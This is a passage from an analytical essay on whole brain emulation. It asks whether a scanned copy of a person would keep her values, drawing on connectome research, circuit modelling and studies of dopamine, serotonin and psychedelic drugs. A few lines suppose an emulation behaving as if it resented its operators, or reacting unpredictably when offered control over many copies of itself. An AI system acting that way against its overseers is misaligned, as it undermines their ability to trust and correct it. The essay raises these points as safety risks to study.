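Those who think valuing requires feeling can reply that Ruth was going to wake up. She could still love her son during that hour because at other times she ached for him and was glad to see him. On this view, if Daniel's suffering has never hurt the copy, it has a policy of helping him, but his life does not matter to it. Saying that the copy loves Daniel would be like saying that a burglar alarm is afraid of burglars. A functionalist would answer that the two cases differ because the copy has all the effects of love,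 while an alarm has almost none of the effects of fear.

The functionalist answer seems more convincing for principles than for attachments. People can be committed to keeping their promises without feeling much about it, so an unfeeling copy could plausibly share that commitment. It is harder to believe that it could share a mother's love. The copy might therefore fully have some of Ruth's values and only behave as if it had others.

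### Safety and the emulation's own good

An exact copy of Ruth would be as safe to trust as she was, whether or not it was conscious. A lack of consciousness would not make its values drift from hers later, because the same rule f would govern how they changed. Block's doubts therefore do little to weaken the safety argument, but Cao's could weaken it a lot. Wyeth's warning about copies forced to work without reward would still apply, because even an unconscious copy could come to behave exactly as if it resented its operators.

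An emulation's welfare may depend entirely on whether it has experiences. Seth holds that consciousness brings moral status and the potential for suffering. If emulations are conscious, running a thousand copies of a researcher on an urgent problem could make a thousand minds suffer from overwork. Alan Jasanoff, a researcher interviewed for the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, wonders how a virtual consciousness could escape virtual equivalents of suffering and death. If emulations are not conscious, they may have nothing to lose, but people who gave up their brains in the hope of a longer life would have no further experiences, even if the copy counted as the same person in other respects.

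Asking the emulation whether it is conscious would not settle the question, because an exact copy of someone who believed she was conscious would say yes whether or not it was. Block suggests testing other AI systems by training one on text with no first-person descriptions of experience and seeing whether it still develops a first-person point of view. This test would not work for an emulation of Ruth, because the emulation would start with all her memories of feeling things.

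## How much of the brain has to be copied?

A real scan of Ruth's brain would not be exact, so keeping her values would depend on which details a model can get wrong without changing those values. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail at which a brain could be emulated, from crude models of whole brain regions, through networks of firing neurons, to single molecules and quantum effects. Most experts at their workshop expected an emulation to need a middle level that models the electrical behavior of each neuron and perhaps the concentrations of chemicals inside it.

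Researchers don't yet know how much of the brain has to be copied. Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing brain simulations on ten kinds of detail and found none that scored highly on all ten. When Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed neuroscientists, the median estimate was about a 40% chance that the structure of a preserved brain would be enough, in theory, for a successful emulation. Most respondents thought memory is stored mainly in the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections, but a majority also thought that reading out a memory would require knowing the types and positions of at least some individual molecules.

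In small animals, researchers can compare a model with recordings of most of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues think this will probably never be possible in people, so anything the scan of Ruth's brain missed would have to come from guesswork or from other brains.

### From wiring to molecules

The table lists the main levels of detail. The effects in the last column are informed guesses, because nobody has tested them on an emulation.

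| Level | What it does | Can a scan capture it? | What an error could do to Ruth's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectome | Determines which neurons can signal to which through synapses | Yes, apart from tracing mistakes | Daniel's face no longer brings up the feelings that went with it |
| Synaptic strength | Sets how much a signal affects the next neuron | Partly, because the size of a synapse gives an estimate | Fear of loss and hope of gain are both present, but in the wrong proportion |
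| Receptor and ion-channel types | Determine whether a signal excites or inhibits a neuron, and how easily the neuron fires | Partly, with molecular labels | Worry no longer restrains the emulation |
| Neuromodulators | Change how many neurons respond at once | The cells and receptors involved, but not the momentary levels | Moods change, and so do the things that feel rewarding |
| Update rules | Govern how activity and chemistry change neurons and synapses | No, experiments must supply them | The emulation starts out like Ruth but learns different lessons from events |
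| Glia | Regulate the chemistry around neurons and influence synapses | Their shapes and positions, but not their activity | Unknown, possibly slow changes in mood and learning |
| Gene expression | Determines which proteins each cell makes | Partly, by labeling RNA and proteins | Cells no longer adapt to lasting conditions such as stress |

Electron microscopes show the first level well but most of the others poorly. For example, two receptors that have opposite effects on a neuron can look the same in the image. Expansion microscopy may help. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells, which spreads its contents far enough apart for a light microscope to resolve synapses, and they attach glowing labels to chosen molecules. But they have to choose the molecules in advance. Since scanning destroys the brain, a team that later discovered it needed another receptor could not go back and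 label it.

Chemical preservation may lose less information about the brain than the microscopes do. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues note that the best current method should keep proteins, fats and genetic material in place, but it lets the electrical and chemical gradients across cell membranes run down.

Neuromodulation is especially hard to copy because it involves so many signals. Besides dopamine and serotonin, the brain uses many neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that can act for longer than ordinary transmitters because nothing clears them away quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues say that sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of modulating signals, and that most brain models leave neuromodulation out. The neuropeptide oxytocin influences bonding between human mothers and newborns. If a model left it out, Ruth's existing love for Daniel might survive in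 the synapses that oxytocin had already shaped, but the emulation might bond less readily with a new grandchild.

### Signals outside the wiring

The worm *C. elegans* has roughly 300 neurons. Researchers published its connectome in 1986, but according to Zanichelli and colleagues, the best models still reproduce only the worm's basic movement and simple responses to its surroundings.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured how signals travel through the worm's head. They used light to activate one neuron at a time in 113 worms and recorded which other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs. They compared the results with a simulation based on the connectome.

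Pairs of neurons with a stronger predicted response tended to have a stronger measured one, but overall the simulation's predictions fitted the measurements worse than if it had given every pair the same average response. The team then kept the wiring fixed and let a computer choose the strength and sign (excitatory or inhibitory) of each connection to best fit the measurements. The match improved but remained poor, which suggests that better measurements of synaptic strength would not have solved the problem.

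Part of the explanation is that neurons also release chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid to cells they have no synapse with. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet activating it produced strong responses in several neurons that stayed quiet in the simulation. In mutant worms that cannot release these chemicals normally, the responses shrank or disappeared. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only this way, sometimes in less than a second.

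The result may not fully apply to people. Drifting chemicals carry signals well in a tiny animal, but Randi and colleagues note that a larger brain might limit the speed, strength and reach of those signals. Their simulation also relied on assumptions about how neurons behave, which could explain some of the mismatch.

A scan of the wiring alone would miss these hidden signals, but a more detailed scan might recover some of them. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* gives a draft map of them, based on which neurons make each neuropeptide and which have a receptor for it. A human version would need molecular labels across the whole brain and laboratory tests of which molecules bind to which receptors.

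### What simulated flies can do

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Its video shows a virtual fly following taste cues toward food, stopping to clean simulated dust off itself, and then eating. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the brain model has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections, taken from the connectome of an adult fly. Every 15 milliseconds, the program sends the model new sensory signals and uses the activity of a few output neurons to steer the virtual body.

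A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. The simulation uses only a few of them, and the team set by hand how strongly each one affects movement. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then determine how the legs move. The simulated fly can also see, but what it sees has little effect on what it does.

Eon Systems acknowledges that the simulated fly largely lacks learning, internal state and hormonal changes. A real fly's response to sugar depends on whether it is hungry, and mating and recent experience also change its behavior. Hunger is perhaps the nearest thing a fly has to a changing priority, and copying the connectome did not reproduce it.

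Lifelike movement is weak evidence that the brain model is right. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes an experiment in which Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington attached a simulated worm nervous system to a fly's body. After they trained an artificial neural network to translate between the two, the fly walked. Such movement can evidently come mostly from the trained network. Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, told The Transmitter that the company's fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

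The brain model without the body gives better evidence of how much wiring can do. As Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, its builders gave every neuron the same electrical properties and set each connection's strength by multiplying its number of synapses by a single constant, found by trial and error. Despite these simplifications, activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons also activates the neurons that control feeding. According to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, a model of the fly's visual system accurately predicts which neurons respond to different sights, though most predictions from such models have concerned simple functions that scientists already understood.

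Wiring may explain less in people than in flies. Mineault points out that fly brains are very similar to one another and that their wiring largely fixes what they do, whereas much of what the mammalian cortex does is learned. Ruth's devotion to Daniel developed over decades of experience, so it probably depends more than a fly's taste for sugar does on finely adjusted connection strengths and the rules that adjusted them.

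### Different circuits, same rhythm

Crabs have a small group of neurons that drives the rhythmic movements of the stomach. *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018) reports that many properties that matter to such circuits vary two- to sixfold between animals, although all the animals produce healthy rhythms. Each crab seems to have its own combination of these properties that works well enough.

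This is encouraging for emulation, because a circuit that works with many different settings does not have to be copied perfectly. But the differences still matter under stress. When Marder and her colleagues changed the circuits' temperature or acidity, the rhythm held up well until the conditions became extreme. Then the circuits failed in different ways, because their hidden settings differed.

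Model fitting could cause the same problem in an emulation if the modelers found settings that reproduced Ruth's ordinary conversation but differed from her own. The emulation could be as careful with money and as kind on the telephone as Ruth, yet react differently from her if someone offered it control of a thousand copies of itself. The modelers would have little chance of predicting this from its ordinary behavior. The risk is smaller if the modelers measure Ruth's own settings instead of searching for any that fit.

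*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (Fournier, Alonso and Marder, 2025) compares the effects of changing synapses and changing neurons' own currents in 100 computer models of the crab circuit, which produce similar rhythms in different ways. Each model had three neurons and 34 adjustable strengths, seven for synapses and 27 for currents within the neurons. Most of these currents flow through ion channels, which are tiny pores in the cell membrane. The researchers changed the strengths at random, by up to 100%, and counted how often the rhythm survived. In all 100 models, changing the neurons' own currents disrupted the rhythm more easily than changing the synapses did.

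This is a problem for any plan that relies on wiring, because electron microscopy gives an estimate of synaptic strength but shows almost nothing about ion channels. The models also suggest that the ratio between currents can matter more than their size. In one example, a neuron stopped firing when its sodium current fell and an opposing potassium current rose. Another neuron also lost some of its sodium current but kept firing, because its potassium current had fallen even further. Human neurons depend on a similar balance between currents, although a stomach rhythm is far simpler than a human value.

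### Moment-to-moment dynamics and update rules

The 2026 memo that estimated the running cost of an emulation distinguishes *moment-to-moment dynamics* from update rules. The dynamics determine how a neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds to seconds. Update rules determine how synapses strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, and how they form and disappear over days and weeks. In Sandberg and Bostrom's notation, both belong to the rule f, but a model could reproduce the dynamics correctly and still have the wrong update rules.

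Most brain simulations leave out the brain's slow changes and keep every synapse fixed. An emulation built this way might act plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not learn or form lasting memories.

The memo treats moment-to-moment dynamics as fairly robust, since people can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and speak, but it considers update rules delicate because drugs, lack of sleep and small genetic differences affect learning and emotion. It predicts that an emulation with slightly wrong update rules would resemble someone after long-term drug exposure. Ruth's family would recognize her emulation, but it would learn and manage its emotions differently and have a somewhat different personality. Worse errors might push it into states that no living brain can enter.

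The prediction is plausible, but the evidence for it is not specific to update rules. Many drugs also immediately change how neurons respond, which is why a sedative can work within an hour. The effects of these drugs and the crab models suggest that moment-to-moment dynamics are delicate too. A patient who can still speak after losing brain tissue may not have kept the same priorities.

A stronger reason to worry about update rules is that their errors can accumulate. Suppose a faulty rule strengthened a group of synapses by an extra 0.1% each day. The error would be less than 1% after a week but about 44% after a year (1.001^365 ≈ 1.44).

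Living neurons have ways of preventing such runaway changes. Marder mentions models in which neurons regulate their own excitability by bringing it back toward a set level. An emulation that reproduced this regulation accurately might correct some of its own copying errors, but one with the wrong set level would gradually drift away from the original even if the scan were perfect.

The rules are hard to learn because imaging a synapse in full detail destroys it, so researchers can't image the same one that way twice. They would have to grow many similar neurons in the laboratory, stimulate them, and examine different ones at different times. According to the memo, people probably differ mostly in their wiring, so one set of rules might serve nearly everyone. In that case, a mistake in the rules would affect every emulation.

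### Restarting a silent brain

Surgeons sometimes stop a patient's circulation to repair the aorta, the body's main artery. They first cool the patient, in some operations to 20°C or below, so that the brain needs very little oxygen. The brain's electrical activity fades as the patient cools and returns as the patient warms up. Long-term memory and personality usually survive, and McKenzie and colleagues note that both can also survive when cold stops the heart, as in some avalanche victims. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues add that in mature neurons from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, many of the small spines that receive signals disappear in the cold and grow back in the same places on rewarming.

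These recoveries suggest that an emulation of Ruth would not need to resume the exact pattern of firing her brain had when it stopped. It may not need her neuromodulator levels from that moment either, since a living brain brings these back to normal by itself. An emulation could do so only if it modeled the cells and rules that control them.

The evidence has some gaps. *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* found slow electrical waves in three of the nine patients with usable recordings, so the brain is not always completely silent during the operation. *Cerebral Perfusion and Neuromonitoring during Complex Aortic Arch Surgery* gives a stroke rate of 2% to 8% after this kind of surgery, and brain scans often show new damage in patients without obvious symptoms. Follow-up studies tend to measure thinking and memory. A trial described in *Optimization of Hypothermic Protocols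 for Neurocognitive Preservation in Aortic Arch Surgery*, for example, compared patients' cognitive test scores before surgery and four weeks after. A patient could do well on such tests and still care about different things, although close relatives would probably notice a large change.

More importantly, these patients wake up with their own synapses, receptors and update rules, because cooling pauses brain activity without replacing any of them. Their recovery shows that a brain can restart after losing its current activity. It doesn't show what would happen if the brain ran on slightly wrong rules, so it does little to test the memo's prediction.

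An experiment on mouse tissue comes a little closer. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026) cooled slices of hippocampus so fast that the fluid in them turned to glass instead of ice. They kept some slices in this state for up to a week, with all molecular movement stopped. After rewarming, the neurons fired again, and their synapses could still undergo long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in strength that scientists consider important for learning.

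But the tissue did not behave exactly as before. At one type of synapse, brief bursts of signals produced less temporary strengthening than in fresh slices. At another, long-term potentiation increased responses by about 48%, compared with 25% in fresh tissue. These are small changes in how synapses respond to experience, similar to the errors raised as a concern in the memo, and they occurred even though the structure looked normal under the microscope. The experiment used slices rather than living animals, so it could not test whether the changes would have affected a mouse's behavior.

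### Why shared errors are worse

Asking whether errors cancel out makes it easier to reconcile the evidence for robustness with the evidence for fragility. For example, if a neuron adds up 10,000 inputs of one unit each, the correct total is 10,000.

Suppose the model typically gets each input wrong by 10%, and the errors are independent. Some inputs are too strong and others too weak, so the errors mostly cancel. The typical error in the total grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

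0.1 × √10,000 = 10 units, or 0.1% of the total.

Now suppose a badly calibrated label makes every input 10% too strong. These errors don't cancel, so the total is 11,000. The error is 10%, a hundred times as large as in the previous case.

Shared errors can do even more damage when a neuron balances opposing inputs, especially if the errors affect only one side. Suppose 10,000 excitatory inputs each add one unit and 9,000 inhibitory inputs each subtract one, leaving a total of 1,000. If the model makes only the excitatory inputs 10% too strong, the total doubles to 2,000. If it makes both kinds 10% too strong, the total rises only to 1,100. Independent errors of 10% in all 19,000 inputs would typically change the total by only about 14 units, or 1.4%.

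Many mistakes in tracing neurons are probably close to independent, such as a missing synapse in one place and an extra one in another. Other errors are systematic. For example, software may consistently overlook the thinnest branches. If Ruth's brain spent years in storage, the antibodies used to label receptors might bind less well to one kind, and the model would have too few of those receptors everywhere. A wrong update rule for one type of neuron would affect every neuron of that type. If those neurons released dopamine, the error could affect what the emulation found rewarding in almost every part of its life.

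Scattered errors cancel out only in traits that depend on many inputs at once. Ruth's memory of one afternoon with Daniel may depend on far fewer synapses than her general caution does, so scattered errors could erase the memory and leave the caution intact. An emulation that had lost some afternoons would still have thousands of other reasons to love Daniel, but a systematic error could weaken its response to all of them. Systematic errors are therefore the greater threat to values, and an emulation team would probably protect Ruth's values better by checking its receptor measurements and update rules than by searching for the last missing synapses.

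## How much do values depend on brain chemistry?

Some drugs act on the same kind of receptor throughout the brain, so their effects give some idea of what a systematic copying error in an emulation's chemistry could do. The clearest evidence comes from dopamine agonists, which doctors prescribe for restless legs syndrome and for Parkinson's disease, in which dopamine-releasing neurons gradually die. Patients on these drugs keep their memories, and most of their wiring presumably stays as it was. Yet some develop impulse control disorders and begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively, often with no history of doing so.

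### How often dopamine agonists change behavior

*Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (Corvol et al., 2018) followed 411 patients for up to five years, with yearly interviews by specialists. Of the 306 who had no impulse control disorder at the start, an estimated 46% developed one within five years. The rate was about 52% among patients who had ever taken a dopamine agonist and 12% among those who never had, although the second group was small and its true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 30%. Overall, the disorders were 4.23 times as common among patients who had ever taken an agonist. Higher doses and longer treatment were each associated with more disorders, and the disorders gradually resolved after patients stopped the drug. Levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, was not strongly associated with the disorders.

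The 46% includes people who developed a disorder and then recovered. At any one time, most patients are unaffected. In Corvol's group, the share with a disorder rose from about 20% to 33% over the five years. *Risk factors for impulse control disorders and related behaviors in Parkinson’s disease* reports rates of 26.5% to 29.3% for another large study. A Spanish study, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders*, found a rate of 12.7% among 613 patients and 1.6% among people without Parkinson's. The rates differ partly because researchers ask different questions. For *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020) used a single item from a standard Parkinson's assessment. They found a disorder in 15.4% of agonist users in Luxembourg, compared with 6.9% of other patients.

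None of these studies assigned the drugs at random, and patients who take agonists may differ from those who don't. But the same disorders also occur in people without Parkinson's. They affect an estimated 6% to 17% of restless legs syndrome patients on agonists, according to the BBC's *Doctors didn't warn women of 'risky sex' drug urges* (2025). In *Dopamine Agonist Increases Risk Taking but Blunts Reward-Related Brain Activity*, Riba, Krämer and colleagues (2008) gave healthy volunteers either the agonist pramipexole or a placebo, without telling them which. Those on pramipexole made riskier choices in a lottery game. Together with the dose effect and the recoveries, this evidence makes it very likely that the drugs themselves are a cause.

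The same drug affects people differently. The German treatment guideline by Witt, Levin and colleagues (2024), *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium*, lists youth, depression, and a personal or family history of alcohol or gambling addiction among the risk factors. An error in an emulation's dopamine system might therefore have little effect on some people and severely harm others.

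### Learning from good and bad surprises

*Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* describes how dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is better than predicted, don't react when it is as predicted, and fire less when it is worse. The difference between the received and predicted reward is called the reward prediction error, and the brain seems to use it to update its expectations.

Clark and Dagher (2014), in *The role of dopamine in risk taking*, explain how two families of receptor may play different roles in learning from good and bad surprises. A burst of dopamine after a good surprise activates D1 receptors, which helps a person learn to repeat the action. D2 receptors are more sensitive and respond even to the low level of dopamine that is always present. When a bad surprise makes the neurons pause, that level drops, the D2 receptors become less active, and the person learns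 to avoid the action. Most agonists keep D2 receptors active, so they could mask the drop and prevent the person from learning from a loss.

Experiments on learning fit this account. According to *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease*, patients on medication learn better from good outcomes than from bad ones, while patients off medication do the opposite. When young patients who had never taken medication started a dopamine agonist, they got better at learning from rewards and worse at learning from punishments.

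A simple gamble shows how much this could matter. Suppose it pays +1 or −1.2 with equal probability. Let V be the value a learner expects from the gamble and R the amount it receives, so that the prediction error is R − V. After each play, the learner updates V:

V ← V + a₊(R − V) if the result is better than expected,
V ← V + a₋(R − V) if it is worse.

The learning rates a₊ and a₋ determine how much good and bad surprises count. V settles, on average, where the upward and downward adjustments cancel out:

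½a₊(1 − V) + ½a₋(−1.2 − V) = 0, so V = (a₊ − 1.2a₋) / (a₊ + a₋).

If the two rates are equal, V settles at −0.2/2 = −0.1, the gamble's true average. Declining is worth 0, so the learner declines. If good surprises count twice as much as bad ones, V settles at 0.8/3 ≈ 0.27 and the learner accepts, even though it loses an average of 0.1 per play. Halving the weight of bad surprises has the same effect as doubling the weight of good ones, because only the ratio matters. A person who learned this way could remember every loss accurately and still feel that the next bet was worth making.

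The decision on this gamble changes when the ratio passes 1.2. If Ruth weighted good and bad surprises equally, an emulation that overweighted good ones by just over 20% would learn to accept a bet she would have learned to refuse. It would take a larger error to make the emulation accept bets with worse odds. But the same two learning rates could apply to investments, friendships and arguments as well as gambling, so one wrong ratio could make the emulation less cautious in most of its decisions.

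The change might not show at first. An emulation that started with Ruth's value of −0.1 would decline the gamble and so never discover that its learning had changed. If someone persuaded it to play, and its learning rates were 0.1 and 0.05, its expected value would on average rise above zero after five plays. Witt and colleagues note that impulse control disorders can appear long after treatment begins. One woman told the BBC that her urges started after about a year on the drug.

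Learning may also explain why recovery can be slow. Witt and colleagues describe a follow-up of 30 patients in which the severity of the disorders fell by 50% in the first year after they stopped taking agonists and by another 20% in the second. About 30% still had a disorder after two years. If an emulation had learned to gamble under a wrong chemical setting, correcting the setting might leave the habit in its synapses, and the operators might have to restore an earlier copy.

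The model with two learning rates has some experimental support but is probably too simple. *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* describes an experiment by Niv and colleagues in which the model predicted people's choices better than its rivals, and people who learned more from bad surprises took fewer risks. But *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* shows that a learner can develop different attitudes to risk with a single learning rate, if its response to rewards is curved rather than proportional to their size. Riba and colleagues found that pramipexole weakened the response of reward areas to unexpectedly large wins, and they suggest that people on the drug seek bigger rewards to compensate. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that wins simply count for more, but losses could still count for less. Schultz (2019), in *Recent advances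 in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, adds that some dopamine signals concern movement, novelty or motivation, and that no single theory seems to explain them all.

A new drug may help show which receptors matter. In September 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration approved tavapadon for Parkinson's disease. The drug partially activates D1 and D5 receptors, and Ciccone (2026) reports in *FDA Approves Tavapadon for the Treatment of Parkinson Disease* that it was designed to avoid side effects that come from D2 and D3 receptors. If patients on tavapadon rarely develop impulse control disorders, that would support Clark and Dagher's view that stimulating the D2 family is enough to cause them. An emulation team would then need to know which dopamine receptors each neuron had, not just estimate overall dopamine activity.

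### Do endorsed values change, or only impulses?

Ruth's caution was an endorsed value. If an agonist had made her gamble, she might have stayed proud of being careful and hated what she was doing, which would be a failure of control. Or she might have come to think that careful people miss out on life, which would be a change in what she cared about.

Many patients describe something like an urge that felt foreign to them and that they couldn't control. While taking a dopamine agonist, a woman the BBC calls Sarah sold videos of sex acts online and ran up £30,000 of debt from compulsive shopping. She told the BBC, "I knew that the behaviour wasn't me, but I couldn't control it". Another patient, Claire, went out in the early hours to look for sex with strangers, although she had a partner. She said some part of her knew it was wrong, but also that she hardly knew she was doing it. Her urges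 disappeared almost immediately when she stopped the drug, and she now feels ashamed.

These memories come from people who had recovered and had a reason to distance themselves from what they had done. Interviews with people who still have the urges are more mixed. Tayim, Panicker and colleagues (2024), in *A qualitative study exploring the clinical phenomenology and impact of hypersexuality*, interviewed nine Parkinson's patients whose sexual urges had increased sharply. Six said the urges fitted their values. One woman wished she had had more sex earlier in life, and another did not particularly want to lose the urges but wanted to be able to discuss them with her husband. Others felt the urges conflicted with their beliefs. One man called himself a horrible person, and a woman with a strict upbringing was ashamed of masturbating.

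A person can say that a desire fits his values without endorsing everything it leads to. Six of the nine had tried to reduce or stop the behavior, in some cases for a partner's sake. One man abstained because his wife was unhappy, which suggests that he still cared about her while wanting something that hurt her. The sample was also small and probably unrepresentative. Doctors and clinics had identified 33 possible participants, and at least one refused out of embarrassment, so the people who felt most ashamed may have been the least likely to talk.

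Concealment is also hard to interpret. *A Conditioned Response as a Measure of Impulsive-Compulsive Behaviours in Parkinson's Disease* notes that many patients don't report these behaviors, either because they are embarrassed or don't know about the link with their illness. A man who hides his gambling may be ashamed of it, or he may know that his wife would stop him. Witt and colleagues advise doctors to ask relatives as well, because some patients feel satisfaction rather than distress.

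Relatives often see the clearest change. In a BBC television report transcribed in GoTranscript's *Calls grow to update UK warnings on dopamine drugs*, a man named Freddie says his father, Bill, a retired teacher with Parkinson's, had been "an incredibly straight-laced, risk-averse person". After starting drugs that boost dopamine activity, Bill drove erratically, watched pornography openly, sold the family home and lost around £300,000, much of it apparently to a romance scam. Freddie said the money meant nothing compared with the pain of losing his dad. He could see that his father no longer acted cautiously, but not whether he still believed in caution.

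Patients who haven't been warned that a drug can cause urges may also conclude that those urges reveal who they really are. In 2007 the MHRA, the UK's medicines regulator, told doctors in *Dopamine agonists* that compulsive gambling and increased libido might be rare effects of these drugs. Twenty women with restless legs syndrome told the BBC in 2025 that their doctors had not warned them of the risks. In 2026, after a further BBC investigation, the regulator began reviewing the warnings for eight agonists, as NR Times and other outlets reported, and agreed to describe the side effects as "common" instead of "rare". Parkinson's UK's *Spotlight on impulse control behaviours and disorders in people with Parkinson's* reports that one in four patients on dopamine drugs had no recorded discussion of the risk in the previous year.

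*Parkinson's disease under dopamine replacement therapy as a human framework* offers a partial explanation for why impulses can change while endorsed values stay the same. Rapid changes in dopamine seem to correspond more closely to how much people want something than to how much they enjoy it, although the brain-imaging evidence comes from small groups. People can therefore want something more without enjoying it or approving of it more. Overall, the evidence suggests that dopamine agonists mostly change impulses first, and that some people then adjust their values to fit.

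An emulation might be more likely to make that adjustment. Claire could stop her medication and look back on her behavior with her old judgment restored, but an emulation with a faulty dopamine system would have the fault from the start. Unless someone corrected the model, it could spend years finding reasons for what it wanted, and eventually it might sincerely endorse a life Ruth would have found reckless.

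### Serotonin drugs, personality and moral judgment

Serotonin drugs usually have less dramatic effects, but some of those effects relate more directly to moral values. The best-known of these drugs are selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), antidepressants that slow the removal of serotonin from synapses.

Tang, DeRubeis and colleagues (2009), in *Personality Change During Depression Treatment*, randomly assigned 240 adults with depression to the SSRI paroxetine, a placebo or cognitive therapy. Neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions, fell much more on paroxetine than on the placebo, and extraversion rose more. Recovery from depression alone did not explain the difference, because among patients whose depression improved equally, those on paroxetine reported 6.8 times as much change in neuroticism as those on the placebo. Knutson and colleagues (1998), in *Selective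 Alteration of Personality and Social Behavior by Serotonergic Intervention*, gave paroxetine or a placebo to 51 people without depression for four weeks. Those on paroxetine became less hostile and cooperated more on a puzzle. The two trials tested different traits, so they support each other only loosely. A person who becomes calmer or friendlier may also still have the same principles.

In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010), Crockett and her colleagues gave about two dozen healthy volunteers the SSRI citalopram, a different kind of drug and a placebo on separate days. Each time, the volunteers judged moral dilemmas such as whether to push one man to his death to save five other people. They were more likely to judge such emotionally vivid harms unacceptable when they had taken citalopram.

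A larger trial, *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm in Moral Decision Making* (Crockett and colleagues, 2015), replaced imaginary deaths with real electric shocks. It compared citalopram with a placebo in 89 people, and levodopa with a placebo in another 86. Volunteers could give up money to reduce the number of painful shocks they or a stranger would receive. On placebo, they gave up about 35 pence per shock to spare themselves and 44 pence to spare the stranger. Citalopram raised these amounts to about 60 and 73 pence. On levodopa, people gave up about 35 pence in either case, so they did not put the stranger's pain above their own.

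The second trial supports the idea that serotonin affects aversion to harm, but it used a different task, so it isn't an exact replication of the first. Both trials also used single doses, whose effects can differ from those of weeks of treatment. The results are still a warning for emulation, because a change in brain chemistry altered how much money volunteers would give up to avoid hurting people, without their having to change their minds about whether hurting people is wrong. An emulation responsible for other people would make such trade-offs all the time.

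### Psychedelics, openness and belief

Psychedelics such as psilocybin, the active drug in magic mushrooms, affect the brain mainly by activating a serotonin receptor called 5-HT2A. Psilocybin wears off within hours, but some changes it causes may last much longer.

*Mystical Experiences Occasioned by the Hallucinogen Psilocybin Lead to Increases in the Personality Domain of Openness* (MacLean, Johnson and Griffiths, 2011) combined data from two experiments with a total of 52 healthy volunteers. Openness, a trait that includes imagination, curiosity and interest in new ideas, rose in the 30 people who had a mystical experience during a session, and was still above its original level more than a year later. But this lasting effect did not occur in everyone, and people who volunteer for such studies may expect psilocybin to change them.

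A later trial raises doubts about whether the effect is specific to psychedelics. *Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment for depression* (Weiss et al., 2024) compared psilocybin with an SSRI in 59 patients, all of whom also received psychological support. In both groups, openness rose by the sixth week and neuroticism fell, with no significant difference between the groups. Recovery from depression or the support itself may account for some of the change.

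Beliefs about the nature of reality could matter even more to an emulation's values than openness does. *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs* (Timmermann et al., 2021) surveyed 866 people before and after they used psychedelics, mostly at ceremonies. On average, people moved away from the view that only physical things exist and toward the view that mind is present throughout nature. The shift lasted at least six months. The survey had no control group, but data from the trial comparing psilocybin with escitalopram suggested a similar shift.

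Replication has been mixed. *Psychedelic Experiences Increase Mind Perception but Do Not Change Atheist-Believer Status* (Nayak et al., 2024) also surveyed several hundred people before and after psychedelic use. Afterward, they attributed more consciousness to animals, plants and objects, but their belief in God and broader metaphysical views changed little or not at all. Blinding is a problem throughout this research because people can usually tell whether they have taken a psychedelic. They may also change their beliefs for ordinary reasons, as someone might after a religious retreat. In that case, the drug causes an experience, and the person responds to it using values they already have.

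### Which chemical settings would an emulation need?

The evidence on dopamine is stronger than the evidence on serotonin or psychedelics, and it suggests that an emulation team should prioritize reproducing the balance between learning from good outcomes and learning from bad ones. That balance depends on the numbers and types of dopamine receptors, how long dopamine stays in the synapse, and how the receptors change the synapses around them, so a team could match the total amount of dopamine and still get the balance wrong.

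The serotonin trials suggest that the team should also prioritize preserving how strongly the prospect of harm counts against other goals. To do this, they would need to get the receptors and the rate of serotonin removal right. Hormones would raise similar problems because they also adjust many neurons at once.

Small errors would probably matter less than these drugs do, since a dose can push a signal well outside its usual range. An emulation with slightly low serotonin might be like Ruth in a bad week. But if nobody corrected the error, the emulation would stay that way and keep learning from its experiences in that state.

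A temporary error in the emulation's chemical levels at startup could have lasting effects, even if the model can correct it. If the error caused a powerful experience, as psilocybin can, the emulation might remember that experience and draw conclusions from it long after its chemistry had settled. Operators could reduce this risk by keeping the synapses fixed until the chemical levels were stable.

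The team would also have to decide which chemical state counts as Ruth's own. Suppose she had taken an antidepressant for the last ten years of her life and an agonist for the last two. A scan of her brain would show receptors that had adapted to both drugs. The emulation could wake up in withdrawal if the model left the drugs out, but including them might preserve an urge to gamble that Ruth had been trying to get rid of. The most faithful choice might be to keep the antidepressant, if Ruth was glad of its effects, and slowly withdraw the agonist. The engineers could not determine this from the scan. They would need to know what Ruth endorsed, preferably from conversations with her before she started the agonist.

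## What do hormones and the body contribute?

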